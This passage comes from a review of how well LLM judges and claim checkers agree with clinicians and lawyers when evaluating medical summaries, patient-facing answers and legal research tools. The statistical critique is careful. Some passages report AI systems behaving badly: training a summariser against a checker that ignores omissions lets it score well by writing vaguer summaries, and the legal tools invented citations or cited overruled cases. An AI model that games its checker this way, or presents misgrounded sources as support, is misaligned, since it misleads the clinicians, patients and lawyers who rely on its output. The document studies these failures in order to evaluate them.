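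The lower percentage does not show that VeriFact is worse at finding unsupported statements in human-written text. The same calculation from AC1 gives an agreement on errors of about 0.72 for human-written claims and at most 0.57 for LLM-written ones. Part of that gap arises because unsupported claims are far more common in the human-written summaries, which makes a high value easier to reach. A judge that always answered "supported" would score only about 60% on the human-written claims, so VeriFact's 79.2% is good evidence that it can tell supported claims from unsupported ones. The 88.8% on LLM-written claims, though higher, is much weaker evidence of this.

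The share of a human-written summary that counts as supported also depends on who judges it and by what rules. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to check 33,522 facts from physicians' discharge summaries for 200 MIMIC-III admissions against the earlier notes, and found support for only 18.8%. They checked the whole discharge summary, including plans for medication and follow-up, while VeriFact-BHC covers only the account of the stay. Their judge was also stricter, because it did not accept clinical inference and required a single section of the notes to support the whole fact. It found support for about 65% of the facts in LLM-written summaries, far below the 91% or more labelled "supported" in VeriFact-BHC. Before comparing two such rates, a hospital needs to check which parts of the summaries were judged and how strictly.

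### Claims garbled by splitting

Atomic claims are easier to label than whole sentences. A sentence can contain several claims that need different labels, so a single label for the sentence is ambiguous. Human-written notes also contain fragments, questions and instructions that are neither true nor false. These made up 19.8% of human-written sentences but only 0.4% of the atomic claims that the LLM extracted from the same text.

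However, the LLM can extract a well-formed claim that the summary never made. One summary listed a chest X-ray, an ECG, CT scans and an echocardiogram, and said they showed no sign of several conditions, including an infection around the eye. The LLM turned part of this into the claim that the echocardiogram showed no sign of the eye infection. An echocardiogram is an ultrasound of the heart and cannot show the eyes. The judge's label for this claim doesn't indicate whether the original sentence was right.

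The choice of model also affects this step. *FactEHR*, a dataset of 2,168 clinical notes from three hospital systems, compares how LLMs split notes into facts. Google's Gemini produced highly relevant and accurate facts, while Llama 3, from the same family as VeriFact's model, produced fewer and less consistent ones. If the model omits a claim at this stage, the judge never checks it, so an error in that claim cannot lower the score.

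### When the record is wrong

VeriFact prompts its judge to treat the retrieved facts as true. If an early note wrongly lists a penicillin allergy and a later note corrects it, both stay in the record, and the search may return only the first. VeriFact would then label the false allergy as supported. Clinicians often copy text from one note to the next, so a mistake can appear many times and look well confirmed.

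Comparing VeriFact with clinicians cannot reveal this problem, because the clinicians also judged each statement against the record. If both accepted the false allergy, both would be counted as correct. Conversely, if a new patient's earlier records are at another hospital, VeriFact will mark much of their medical history as not addressed, even when the patient and the doctor both know it to be true.

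VeriFact did better when it searched the patient's whole record than only the current stay (88.8% against 83.6% on LLM-written claims). But searching the whole record also brings in older notes, which may contain mistakes or facts that are no longer true.

### What the summary leaves out

Like the judge that scored Zhang and colleagues' summaries, VeriFact does not detect omissions, so a summary that leaves out a new blood thinner can score 100%. Dua and colleagues measured omissions by comparing LLM-written summaries with the physicians' own. The physicians' summaries included 6,301 facts that the earlier notes supported. A general-purpose model left out 67% of these facts, and a medical model left out 57%. Some of these omissions may be harmless, since two good summaries can include different details.

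*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* uses a panel of LLM judges to check whether a summary contains the key facts, whereas VeriFact checks whether the record supports the summary's claims. A hospital would need both kinds of check. VeriFact, like Ragas, also gives every claim equal weight. The labelling rules in *CARE* (2026), a paper on medical summarisation, instead classify each sentence in a hospital course as essential, relevant or not relevant, and separately mark whether the record supports it.

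A checker's failure to detect omissions matters more when developers use it to train a model, because the model can reduce its errors by writing shorter, vaguer summaries with less to check. In *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026) guarded against this when they used VeriFact-BHC to help train a summariser. They had a small checker compare several summaries of the same evidence, and taught the summariser to prefer the better-supported summary in a pair only if both made a similar number of claims.

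Training cut the share of contradicted claims from 10.7% to 1.9% according to their own checker, which had guided the training, but only from 11.6% to 6.4% according to a separate GPT-4o judge. This gap is an example of the circularity that Clarke and Dietz warned about. The new summaries are probably still better, since two researchers who compared pairs without knowing which model wrote them preferred the trained model's for accuracy 56 times out of 100 and the original's 18 times.

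The small checker was useful as a training signal but would not be safe as a warning system. On the development patients, its most confident flags for contradicted claims were right only 29% of the time and caught 18% of such claims. About 8% of the statements were contradicted, so a flagged statement was more than three times as likely as an average one to be contradicted. That was enough to choose between whole summaries, where the checker's mistakes partly average out. A clinician reading individual flags would find that most were false alarms, and would still miss most of the errors.

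### The published version and later work

*NEJM AI* published the peer-reviewed version of the VeriFact study on 24 December 2025. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) describes the accompanying dataset, which has 13,070 statements instead of 13,290 and includes verdicts from nine judge models in the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma families. Testing several models partly answers the objection that Llama was judging its own writing.

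Open Source For You's *Open VeriFact-BHC From Stanford Sets New Standard For Verifying Clinical AI Text* gives a slightly higher headline figure of 93.2%, again next to the clinicians' 88.5%. If the 93.2% is for atomic claims, it is a real improvement on 88.8%, but a judge that answered "supported" every time could still score that high. A blog summary of the article, *Verifying Facts in Patient Care Documents Generated by Large Language Models* (2026), attributes the gains to model size and reasoning. Moving from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters added about 7 percentage points, and having the model reason before its verdict added another 4 to 5.

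Other researchers have checked summaries against records in different ways. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (2025) describes a checker that uses numerical and logical tests instead of an LLM. It had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.82 on 3,786 statements. A review, *Artificial Authority*, reports on a judge that rates the whole summary for nine qualities. Its intraclass correlation with clinicians was 0.818, and it took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about 10 minutes for physicians. Hospitals can use these ratings to help compare drafting tools, but the ratings don't identify which sentences a doctor needs to correct.

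The published evidence for VeriFact still comes from one hospital's records, which date from 2001 to 2012. A single LLM wrote all the generated summaries, which is one of the further limits listed in *Anthropic introduces Claude for Healthcare*, a CAP Today news round-up that covers the study. Liu and colleagues' follow-up also used stored records rather than notes from a working ward. A hospital considering VeriFact could first run it silently on new drafts while clinicians check a large sample without seeing its verdicts.

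## Answers to medical questions: where clinicians and LLM judges agree

VeriFact checks text against one patient's record, but many medical questions have no such fixed source. The system has to find the right guideline or study. Clinicians then assess whether the answer is correct, complete and safe, as well as whether the retrieved text supports it. LLM judges agree with clinicians fairly well on correctness but much less on completeness.

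### Expert ratings of 800 answers

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had 18 medical experts examine every stage of a RAG system, making 80,482 judgements in all. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, each answered 200 questions with and without retrieval. Half the questions came from real patients and half were in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The researchers also used expert answers to draw up 1,924 "must-have statements", facts that an adequate answer needs to include.

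| What the experts judged | Judgements | Agreement (alpha) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a retrieved passage supports a must-have statement | 30,784 | 0.757 | 21.8% of the top 16 passages were relevant |
| Which retrieved passages an answer cites | 26,032 | 0.926 | 41% of the retrieved passages GPT-4o cited were relevant |
| Whether each statement in an answer is factual | 15,970 | 0.512 | Retrieval cut GPT-4o's share of factual answers from 68% to 62% |
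| Whether an answer includes each must-have statement | 7,696 | 0.742 | Retrieval cut Llama's coverage by 5.3 percentage points |

For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant. The searches ranked passages by similarity to the question, but the evidence that settles a diagnosis may not resemble the question.

The fall from 68% to 62% is 12 answers out of 200, so chance could explain some of it. For individual statements, GPT-4o's factuality fell by only 1.6 points. But in larger tests, the same kind of retrieval also lowered the accuracy of a newer model, GPT-5.4, by 2.6 points on 2,374 medical benchmark questions and by 5.0 points on 1,278 published clinical cases. When Kim and colleagues improved the search queries and filtered out irrelevant passages, GPT-5.4 recovered most of the loss but still did no better than without retrieval. These questions mostly test established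 knowledge that a strong model already has. Retrieval should help more with a hospital's own protocols or a guideline issued last month.

The experts' agreement on factuality was low, with an alpha of 0.512, which limits what any validation study can show. This is partly because most statements were factual, and alpha, like kappa, falls when one label dominates. Even so, a judge that reached an alpha of 0.5 with one of these experts would agree with that expert about as well as another expert does. With only one expert, a study can't establish whether the judge or the expert is wrong when they disagree.

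### Why a faithfulness score would miss much of this

An answer can be faithful to irrelevant passages. One patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious. The system retrieved passages about Poison Ivy, the comic-book character, and Llama included some of this material in its answer. The passages support the claims taken from them, so a faithfulness judge could reasonably rate those claims as faithful.

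The score also doesn't measure omissions. When the passages lacked a must-have fact, Llama included it 39.4% of the time with retrieval and 46.7% without. The irrelevant passages seem to have led the model to leave out facts it would otherwise have mentioned.

The score can also be too low. The retrieved passages supported only about 41% of the must-have statements, but GPT-4o included 56% of the others, presumably from memory. For every 100 must-have statements, its answers therefore contained about 26 that the passages supported and 33 that they did not. A strict faithfulness judge would mark down roughly half of the must-have statements in these answers, even though experts considered each of them necessary.

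Faithfulness checking should catch some errors. For example, GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that had used that dose. The study measured how the body handles the drug and did not address which dose was safe. A judge would catch this error if it checked whether the study supports the word "safest", but not if it looked only for the drug and the number.

Citations need a separate check because a clinician who followed them would often find a page that did not help, even when the statement was true. About 11% of GPT-4o's references and 35% of Llama's matched no retrieved passage. The researchers checked a subset of these by hand and could not confirm the existence of 13% of GPT-4o's and 77% of Llama's. A real but irrelevant citation was a weaker warning sign. 95.2% of GPT-4o's statements that cited an irrelevant passage were still factual, compared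 with 97.1% of those that cited a relevant one. The gap was wider for Llama, at 85.3% against 94.0%.

### Surgical patients' questions at the Mayo Clinic

Some of the strongest agreement comes from a study of a chatbot used by real patients. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) examined AIVA, which answers questions about preparing for and recovering from surgery. Between March and August 2026, 112 patients had 1,285 exchanges with it. Two physicians rated each exchange without seeing each other's ratings, then discussed any disagreement, with a third physician if necessary.

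The physicians and the judge sorted the exchanges into four categories, based on whether the question was within AIVA's scope and whether AIVA handled it properly. They agreed on 93.1% of the exchanges, with a kappa of 0.852.

| | Physicians: correct | Physicians: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 878 | 35 |
| Judge: incorrect | 50 | 322 |

The judge flagged 322 of the 357 incorrect responses, a sensitivity of 0.902, and passed 878 of the 928 correct ones, a specificity of 0.946. (The paper uses the two terms the other way round because it treats a correct response as the positive class.) If physicians had read only the flagged responses, they would have skipped 71% of all responses and missed 35 incorrect ones.

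It is unclear how serious those 35 incorrect responses were, because "incorrect" covers everything from an incomplete reply to a failure to send a patient for emergency care. Collaco and colleagues reviewed the 50 in-scope answers that physicians accepted and the judge rejected, and found that the judge had rejected half of them as incomplete or not specific enough. They did not do a similar review of the incorrect responses that the judge passed, which are the ones that could harm patients.

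Several features of the test helped the judge. It followed the same decision rules as the physicians and received the passages AIVA had retrieved, a separate clinical knowledge base and examples. The researchers had refined its prompt on 132 simulated questions, which they kept out of the validation set. In some of the incorrect responses, AIVA had failed to find an answer, and these are probably easy to recognise.

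Errors were also common, at 28% of exchanges. If only 5% of responses were incorrect, a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity would give more false warnings than correct ones, and its kappa would fall from 0.837 on the merged categories to about 0.59. A hospital with a more accurate chatbot should therefore expect a lower kappa than the Mayo Clinic's.

The judge and AIVA both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they may make the same mistakes. These figures already count any shared mistakes as the judge's errors, because physicians rated the exchanges separately, but another model might have caught some of the 35. The researchers acknowledge that the confidence intervals are too narrow, because the analysis treats all exchanges as independent even though each patient contributed an average of about 11.

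### Accuracy and completeness in answers about eyes

In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues (2026) had doctors and LLM judges rate the same answers on several qualities. Four language models without retrieval answered 400 questions that people posted under eye-care videos on YouTube. Two judge models compared each answer with a reference answer, and a third broke ties. A senior ophthalmologist and a trainee then rated 640 of the answers.

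| Kappa | Judge and ophthalmologist | Judge and trainee | The two doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.788 | 0.745 | 0.664 |
| Empathy | 0.791 | 0.736 | 0.650 |
| Completeness | 0.436 | 0.471 | 0.572 |

The LLM judge's accuracy ratings agreed more closely with each doctor's than the doctors' did with each other. The judge had an advantage because one of the doctors, the senior ophthalmologist, had prepared the reference answers it used.

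The choice of the 640 answers matters more. To get enough errors, the researchers included many answers the judge had marked inaccurate, which made the numbers of accurate and inaccurate answers roughly equal. This is a sensible way to study disagreements, but kappa from such a sample does not apply to ordinary answers. The judge marked only 296 of the 6,400 answers inaccurate, so it must have passed at least 344 of the 640.

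The judge and the ophthalmologist disagreed on the accuracy of 10.5% of the sample, or about 67 answers. If half of these, about 34, were errors that the judge had passed, they would make up 10% of the passed answers in the sample. At that rate, the judge would have missed about 600 errors among the 6,104 answers it passed in the full set. Its sensitivity over the full set would be about 0.3, and its kappa would be about 0.4, compared with 0.788 on the sample. These figures are only illustrative, because the true split of the disagreements may be different, but they show how a judge can agree well with a doctor on a balanced sample and still miss most of the errors in ordinary use. The same problem affects the study's finding that GPT-5.2 was accurate 99.5% to 100% of the time, because that rate comes from the judge.

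### Completeness, and what counts as an omission

Bulla's doctors and LLM judges rated completeness by deciding whether an answer addressed each medical question in the person's message. This was a fairly simple task, but agreement was still only moderate. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a harder definition, under which an answer is incomplete if an omission could lead a patient to make an unsafe decision or delay care.

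They tested Llama 3.3 70B, the medically trained OpenBioLLM-70B and GPT-5 Mini with rubrics ranging from a three-point scale to a checklist for each question. One of their datasets, MedExpert, contains 540 answers to questions about prenatal care and young adults' mental health. Clinicians had recorded what each answer left out and how much harm the omission could do. By that standard, 34% of the answers were incomplete.

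No judge was much better than chance at identifying incomplete answers on MedExpert, where the best AUROC was 0.56 (chance is 0.5). The best F1 score was 0.52, but a judge that called every answer incomplete would score 0.51. With the checklist, GPT-5 Mini called nearly every answer incomplete, with a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.34. Adding labelled examples to the prompts often raised F1 a great deal but hardly changed AUROC, because the judges flagged more answers without getting better at choosing which ones to flag.

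The judges did a little better on 1,281 conversations from HealthBench, a medical dataset with grading criteria written by clinicians. Their best AUROC was 0.66, excluding a checklist test that was circular because the judges used much the same method that had produced the labels. These labels are less direct evidence of what clinicians think, because GPT-4.1 decided whether each answer met the clinicians' criteria.

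Such judges would save clinicians almost no work. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have to read 90% to 92% of all the answers, about as many as if they picked answers at random.

A clinician and an LLM judge can also agree on a verdict for different reasons. When both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. In one case, the clinician's reason was a missing warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge's was missing advice about conditions such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. A kappa would count this as agreement, but a developer who added only the advice in the judge's response would still leave out the clinician's warning. The judge's point may also be valid, and two clinicians might name different omissions too, so the 24.6% would be easier to interpret next to the same figure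 for pairs of clinicians.

An earlier test by Diekmann and colleagues found the same weakness, according to the review *Artificial Authority*. Three experts rated each of 1,080 answers to patients' questions. On average, five LLM judges matched the expert label 97.6% of the time when asked whether an answer fitted the scientific consensus, but only 68.2% of the time when asked about missing content. OpenBioLLM-70B reached 89% agreement on missing content, yet its AUROC on MedExpert was between 0.49 and 0.52, which is close to chance. The labels in the earlier test were heavily skewed, so a judge could agree with most of them without recognising omissions.

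Checking an answer against a list of essential facts is easier than working out what is missing without one. Kim's experts had such a list and reached an alpha of 0.742 on completeness, whereas Bulla's two doctors, without one, reached a kappa of 0.572. The studies differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but a list should also help an LLM judge. However, clinicians have to write the list, and a chatbot's users will ask questions that no list covers.

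### A correlation that fell from 0.901 to 0.734

Some results seem to show that LLM judges become less reliable as medical systems become more sophisticated. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* (Prabha, Collaco and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash on 150 questions, most of them about recovery from surgery: the unmodified model, one with extra training on example answers, one with retrieval, and a hybrid with both. A Gemini 2.5 Pro judge and one clinical expert scored every answer from 1 to 5 for what the paper calls faithfulness. The judge's score is closer to a measure of correctness, because it compared the answers with reference answers, not retrieved passages.

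The judge's Spearman correlation with the expert was 0.901 for the unmodified model and 0.734 for the hybrid. Prabha and colleagues suggest that the judge may be less reliable on more complex or nuanced output. A simpler explanation is that the hybrid gave fewer bad answers. When most answers deserve a 4 or a 5, small disagreements affect the ranking more, so the correlation falls even if the judge is equally accurate.

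A standard formula estimates the size of this effect. If r is the correlation over the wide range of scores, and u is the narrower standard deviation divided by the wider one, the expected correlation over the narrow range is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

The judge's scores had a standard deviation of 0.84 for the hybrid and 1.70 for the unmodified model. The ratio of the two, u, is about 0.49, which gives an expected correlation of 0.72. Using the expert's standard deviations instead gives an expected correlation of 0.66.

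| System | Standard deviation (judge / expert) | Expected from range alone | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1.70 / 1.64 | – | 0.901 |
| Extra training | 1.08 / 1.10 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.882 |
| Retrieval | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.76–0.77 | 0.821 |
| Hybrid | 0.84 / 0.69 | 0.66–0.72 | 0.734 |

The narrower range is enough to explain the whole fall. All three reported correlations are slightly higher than the formula predicts, but this does not mean that the judge improved, because the formula is only approximate here. It is for Pearson correlations and assumes disagreements of a constant size, while the reported figures are Spearman correlations on a five-point scale with many ties.

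Other figures in the paper also count against the idea that complexity made the judge less reliable. The judge's average score was within 0.1 of the expert's for every system. On a separate hallucination scale, its scores correlated more closely with the expert's for the hybrid (0.813) than for the model with extra training alone (0.725).

The 0.901 correlation may be inflated. Thirty of the questions had nothing to do with surgery, and the unmodified model, which had no instructions to decline them, answered all 30. A judge and an expert could easily agree that these answers deserved low marks. A hospital usually evaluates a system that already handles such questions, so the lower correlation is a more realistic guide to how well the judge would rank its answers.

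### When the experts can tell which answers used retrieval

Human ratings can have biases that a high agreement figure does not reveal. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) tested several models on 50 questions about the German guideline for mouth cancer, with and without access to the guideline. Three experts in oral and maxillofacial surgery scored the answers without being told which model had written them.

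Retrieval helped here, unlike in Kim's study. The answers were all in one 156-page document, and the search had 92% recall with five passages. According to an LLM judge, the share of answers with hallucinated content fell from 42% to 4%. The judge's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.81 with the experts' scores and were within one point of them 95.7% of the time, though one point is a generous margin on a five-point scale where many answers score above 4.

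The researchers had removed citations from the answers so that the experts could not tell which ones had used the guideline. But when asked to guess, the experts were right in 98.5% of 1,498 guesses, so their expectations may have affected their scores. One retrieval system's average score rose from 3.80 in the original round to 4.78 when the experts scored it again, which Vollmer and colleagues consider consistent with expectation bias. The experts agreed very closely in the second round (intraclass correlation 0.965), but raters who share an expectation will also agree with each other.

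The paper therefore gives more weight to the judge, which was not told how each system had produced its answer, and most weight to measures calculated directly from the retrieval logs. But the text the judge read also contained whatever had revealed this to the experts. Its correlation of 0.81 could come partly from the same preference for answers that sound like a guideline, and Vollmer and colleagues accept that it does not show that the judge lacks the experts' bias. Few validation studies ask raters to guess the condition, though doing so takes little effort and would show whether the blinding had worked.

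### How often clinicians check the judge

Literature reviews give a rough idea of how typical these studies are. Li and colleagues reviewed 134 healthcare studies and compared results from some of them, using the three most common measures of agreement with experts.

| Measure | Studies compared | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 13 | 0.66–0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.78 |
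| Correlation | 13 | 0.40–0.94 | 0.69 |

This covers at most 36 of the 134 studies (27%), and fewer if any study appears twice. Other studies may have compared their judge with clinicians using a different measure, such as F1, so the share with some clinical validation could be higher.

The medians are hard to apply to a new judge. The percent agreements include VeriFact's 0.89, but a judge that always answered "supported" might have scored as high. Reliability can also fall sharply when the material changes. In one study in the review, Claude Opus 4.6's kappa with human annotators was 0.78 when it checked medical concepts, but 0.24 after the researchers altered the concepts. Collaco and colleagues cite a study of answers to community health workers in which the best judge matched human raters on only four of 11 criteria.

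Studies vary widely in how many cases they use to test agreement. VeriFact's clinicians labelled 13,290 statements, while the highest agreement in Li's comparison, 0.96, comes from a check of 500 samples. *Artificial Authority* describes a medical question-answering judge whose developers tested it on 94 answers against a single reviewer. Even a large study can contain few examples of a particular error. In the Mayo Clinic's 1,285 exchanges, AIVA wrongly engaged with an out-of-scope question only 33 times. The judge identified 28 of these, and the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 73% to 97%.

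*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) includes only 49 studies, 36 of them from 2025 or 2026. But it has more studies from 2024 than Li's review (12 against 7), so neither review is complete. The evidence is also not fully independent, because Collaco's study, Prabha's study and *Artificial Authority* come from overlapping teams at the Mayo Clinic.

The smallest studies provide almost no evidence of how well an LLM judge works. In *Artificial intelligence-driven clinical guideline recommendations in maternal care*, Pérez, Giraldo-Forero and colleagues (2025) built a RAG system on Colombia's guidelines for pregnancy and childbirth. Seven language models each answered ten questions, and one physician marked the answers right or wrong. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 then scored the answers with Ragas. GPT-3.5 came first on the physician's marks with nine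 correct answers out of ten, but a 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 60% to 98%.

A statistical test found no significant difference between the two judges. For each measure, it compared seven scores from one judge with seven from the other, one per model. A test that small has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large. The researchers warn that the sample was too small. Because the test compared the judges with each other, even a much larger sample would not have shown whether either agreed with the physician. The study's only evidence on that question is a comparison of rankings. The physician preferred GPT-3.5, while the judges' top models for faithfulness were Claude 3.5 and Mistral.

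### What regulators and hospitals ask for

Collaco and colleagues summarise the official principles that most closely apply to their use of an LLM judge. The World Health Organization calls for expert supervision and rigorous evaluation of generative AI in health. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires oversight of high-risk AI systems by people who can override the output and know they may tend to trust it too much. The US Food and Drug Administration and its international partners ask developers to evaluate how well people and AI perform together.

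As the paper describes them, none of these accepts replacing clinicians' review with an LLM judge. They are general principles for medical AI and do not set a minimum kappa for a judge or the number of cases clinicians should check. Whether they apply depends on what the system is for. A judge used to select which messages reach a patient is much closer to clinical care than one used to score past messages for a developer.

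Kim and colleagues cite regulatory guidance that clinicians should be able to review the basis for certain recommendations themselves. A judge's score does not give them that basis, and a list of citations doesn't either if most of the cited passages are irrelevant, as they were in Kim's study.

Studies that follow reporting standards can also be small. Pérez and colleagues followed TRIPOD-LLM, a guideline for reporting studies of language models, but their study had only ten questions and one physician.

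LLM judges' scores may influence hospitals' decisions without any formal approval. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* notes that hospital governance bodies may consult these scores when choosing a model, and that large medical benchmarks such as MedHELM use them to rank models. A hospital that relies on such a ranking also relies on the judge that produced the scores, which clinicians may have tested on quite different material.

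Collaco and colleagues recommend a more limited role, in which the judge screens every response and physicians review the uncertain or risky ones. They say that anyone claiming a judge is as good as a physician should decide in advance how large a difference would be acceptable and run a study big enough to detect it. Physicians would also need to read some of the responses that the judge passes. At the Mayo Clinic's error rates, a random sample of 200 passed responses would contain about eight incorrect ones, which physicians would miss if they read only the flagged responses.

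## Legal research tools and LLM graders compared with lawyers

Legal answers are harder to check than most medical ones because a passage can match a claim word for word and still be the wrong authority for it. A higher court may have overruled it, or it may apply only in another state. The best evidence on how often commercial products make such mistakes comes from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), which tested three American legal research tools and graded every answer by hand. Each tool gave false or wrongly sourced answers to at least one question in six.

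### The Stanford study of commercial tools

The tools were Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. All three retrieve documents from their companies' own databases. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive had claimed that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

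In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues asked each tool, and GPT-4 without retrieval, 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam practice papers. Seventy had answers that depended on the place or date, such as whether employers in one group of states must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers registered the questions before the test, so they could not pick ones the tools got wrong.

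The raters first decided whether an answer was correct. If it was, they checked its citations. The study illustrates the labels with possible answers to the question of whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage:

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Cites a source that supports the claim | "Yes", citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the same-sex marriage case |
| Misgrounded | Cites a source that does not support the claim, or does not apply | "Yes", citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning |
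| Ungrounded | Cites nothing for the claim | "Yes", with no citation |

An answer counts as hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded. It counts as incomplete if the tool declines to answer or gives no citation for its main claims.

Misgrounding is a wider category than unfaithfulness. If the retriever finds a case from the wrong jurisdiction and the model reports it accurately, Magesh and colleagues call the answer misgrounded, because a lawyer who relied on it would be citing the wrong law. A computer scientist would usually call the same answer grounded.

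| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 45% |

The last column is calculated from the rounded figures in the other columns. Ask Practical Law AI ties with Lexis+ AI on the overall hallucination rate only because it so often gave no usable answer. GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to the study summary in LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), so the specialised tools did reduce hallucinations.

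Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a single false statement is enough to fail an answer. If both tools made false statements at the same rate per word, the extra length alone would raise a 17% failure rate to about 26%. Length could therefore explain roughly half of the gap between them. This would not make the errors less of a problem for lawyers, who have more to check in a longer answer.

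Three raters divided the answers among themselves. A fourth, working only from the written instructions, relabelled 48 of them and chose the same final label for 41 (85.4%, kappa 0.77). This is good agreement for such a difficult task, but the sample is small, and a 95% confidence interval for the percentage runs from about 73% to 93%. The 15% disagreement is also large compared with an error rate of 17%, although labelling mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out in the overall rate.

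The researchers deliberately chose hard questions to test the companies' claims, so the rates don't estimate how often the tools fail in a lawyer's ordinary work.

### Errors that a faithfulness judge would miss

Many of the wrong answers cited real cases. Lexis+ AI described the California decision *Arturo D.* as good law, citing *People v. Lopez*, which overturned it. It also said a Missouri ban on camping on state land was in force, citing the state Supreme Court decision that struck it down. Westlaw stated that a court had recognised players' rights to their digital property in the game Second Life, but the cited passage only described what the defendant had announced.

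A faithfulness judge could catch these three errors because the cited opinions contradict the answers. But it would need the right part of each opinion. A judge given only the description of the Missouri ban would probably pass the claim.

Magesh and colleagues also estimated what had contributed to each tool's hallucinations. A single answer could have several causes.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
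|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to find the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Used an authority that does not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoned wrongly | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreed with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

A grader that compares an answer with the retrieved text is best suited to finding reasoning errors, such as confusing a defendant's announcement with a court's ruling. These errors contributed to most of Westlaw's hallucinations but to only slightly more than a quarter of Lexis+ AI's. Lexis+ AI more often retrieved the wrong documents, and it may have reported some of them accurately. An automatic faithfulness score could therefore exaggerate its lead over Westlaw.

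Westlaw also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations after writing the text and leaves out any case that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If so, a checker that starts from the citations would have nothing to check in the sentences most likely to be false.

The researchers decided against using an LLM grader for two reasons. First, the models of the time could not reliably tell a court's holding, the point it decides, from its dicta, passing remarks that do not bind later courts. Second, the cited document often did not show why an answer was wrong, because a later case or a new statute had changed the law. Stronger models have probably weakened the first reason, but the second still applies to any grader that reads only the retrieved text.

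### The vendors' replies and a later test

The first version of the study compared Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a collection of practical guides instead of the full body of case law. Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. LawNext's *Stanford will augment its study finding that AI legal research tools hallucinate* (2024) reported the criticism that followed. Thomson Reuters replied that the researchers had used Practical Law for a purpose it was not meant for, and that Westlaw was the right tool for the work. A law firm's head of knowledge services showed that Westlaw correctly answered one of the questions that Practical Law had got wrong, about why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the same-sex marriage decision. (She was in the majority.)

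The criticism was fair, and Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access. In the fuller test, Westlaw hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two tools.

LexisNexis told LawNext that its own analysis had found a much lower hallucination rate, that the researchers had defined hallucination more broadly, and that it had upgraded the product in late April, after the test. Its advertised promise was narrower than it sounded, covering only whether a linked citation leads to a real document. Magesh and colleagues object that a tool could keep this promise by linking every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case. The objection is persuasive because a lawyer needs the citation to support the claim.

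LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the study with caution because it tested older versions of the products. The 17% and 33% figures are best read as describing the products as they were in spring 2024.

*Fact or Fiction?* (2025), a Princeton thesis, re-examined Westlaw's tool and found that it had improved but still hallucinated. The thesis mainly studied whether LLMs could detect the errors. Five models received a legal question, an answer and the sources it cited, and had to decide whether the answer contained hallucinated information. Some answers had errors inserted on purpose, and others were real Westlaw output. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did much better than the smaller models, and the thesis concludes that they can reliably evaluate legal content.

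This is encouraging for errors that can be caught by checking the cited sources. It doesn't answer Magesh and colleagues' second objection, because a model that receives only those sources can't look up a later case that overruled one of them.

### Legal warrant

*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues that legal AI systems with retrieval tend to cite real documents that are out of date, incomplete or lacking the necessary authority, whereas models without retrieval invented cases. Checking that a citation exists is therefore less useful than it was.

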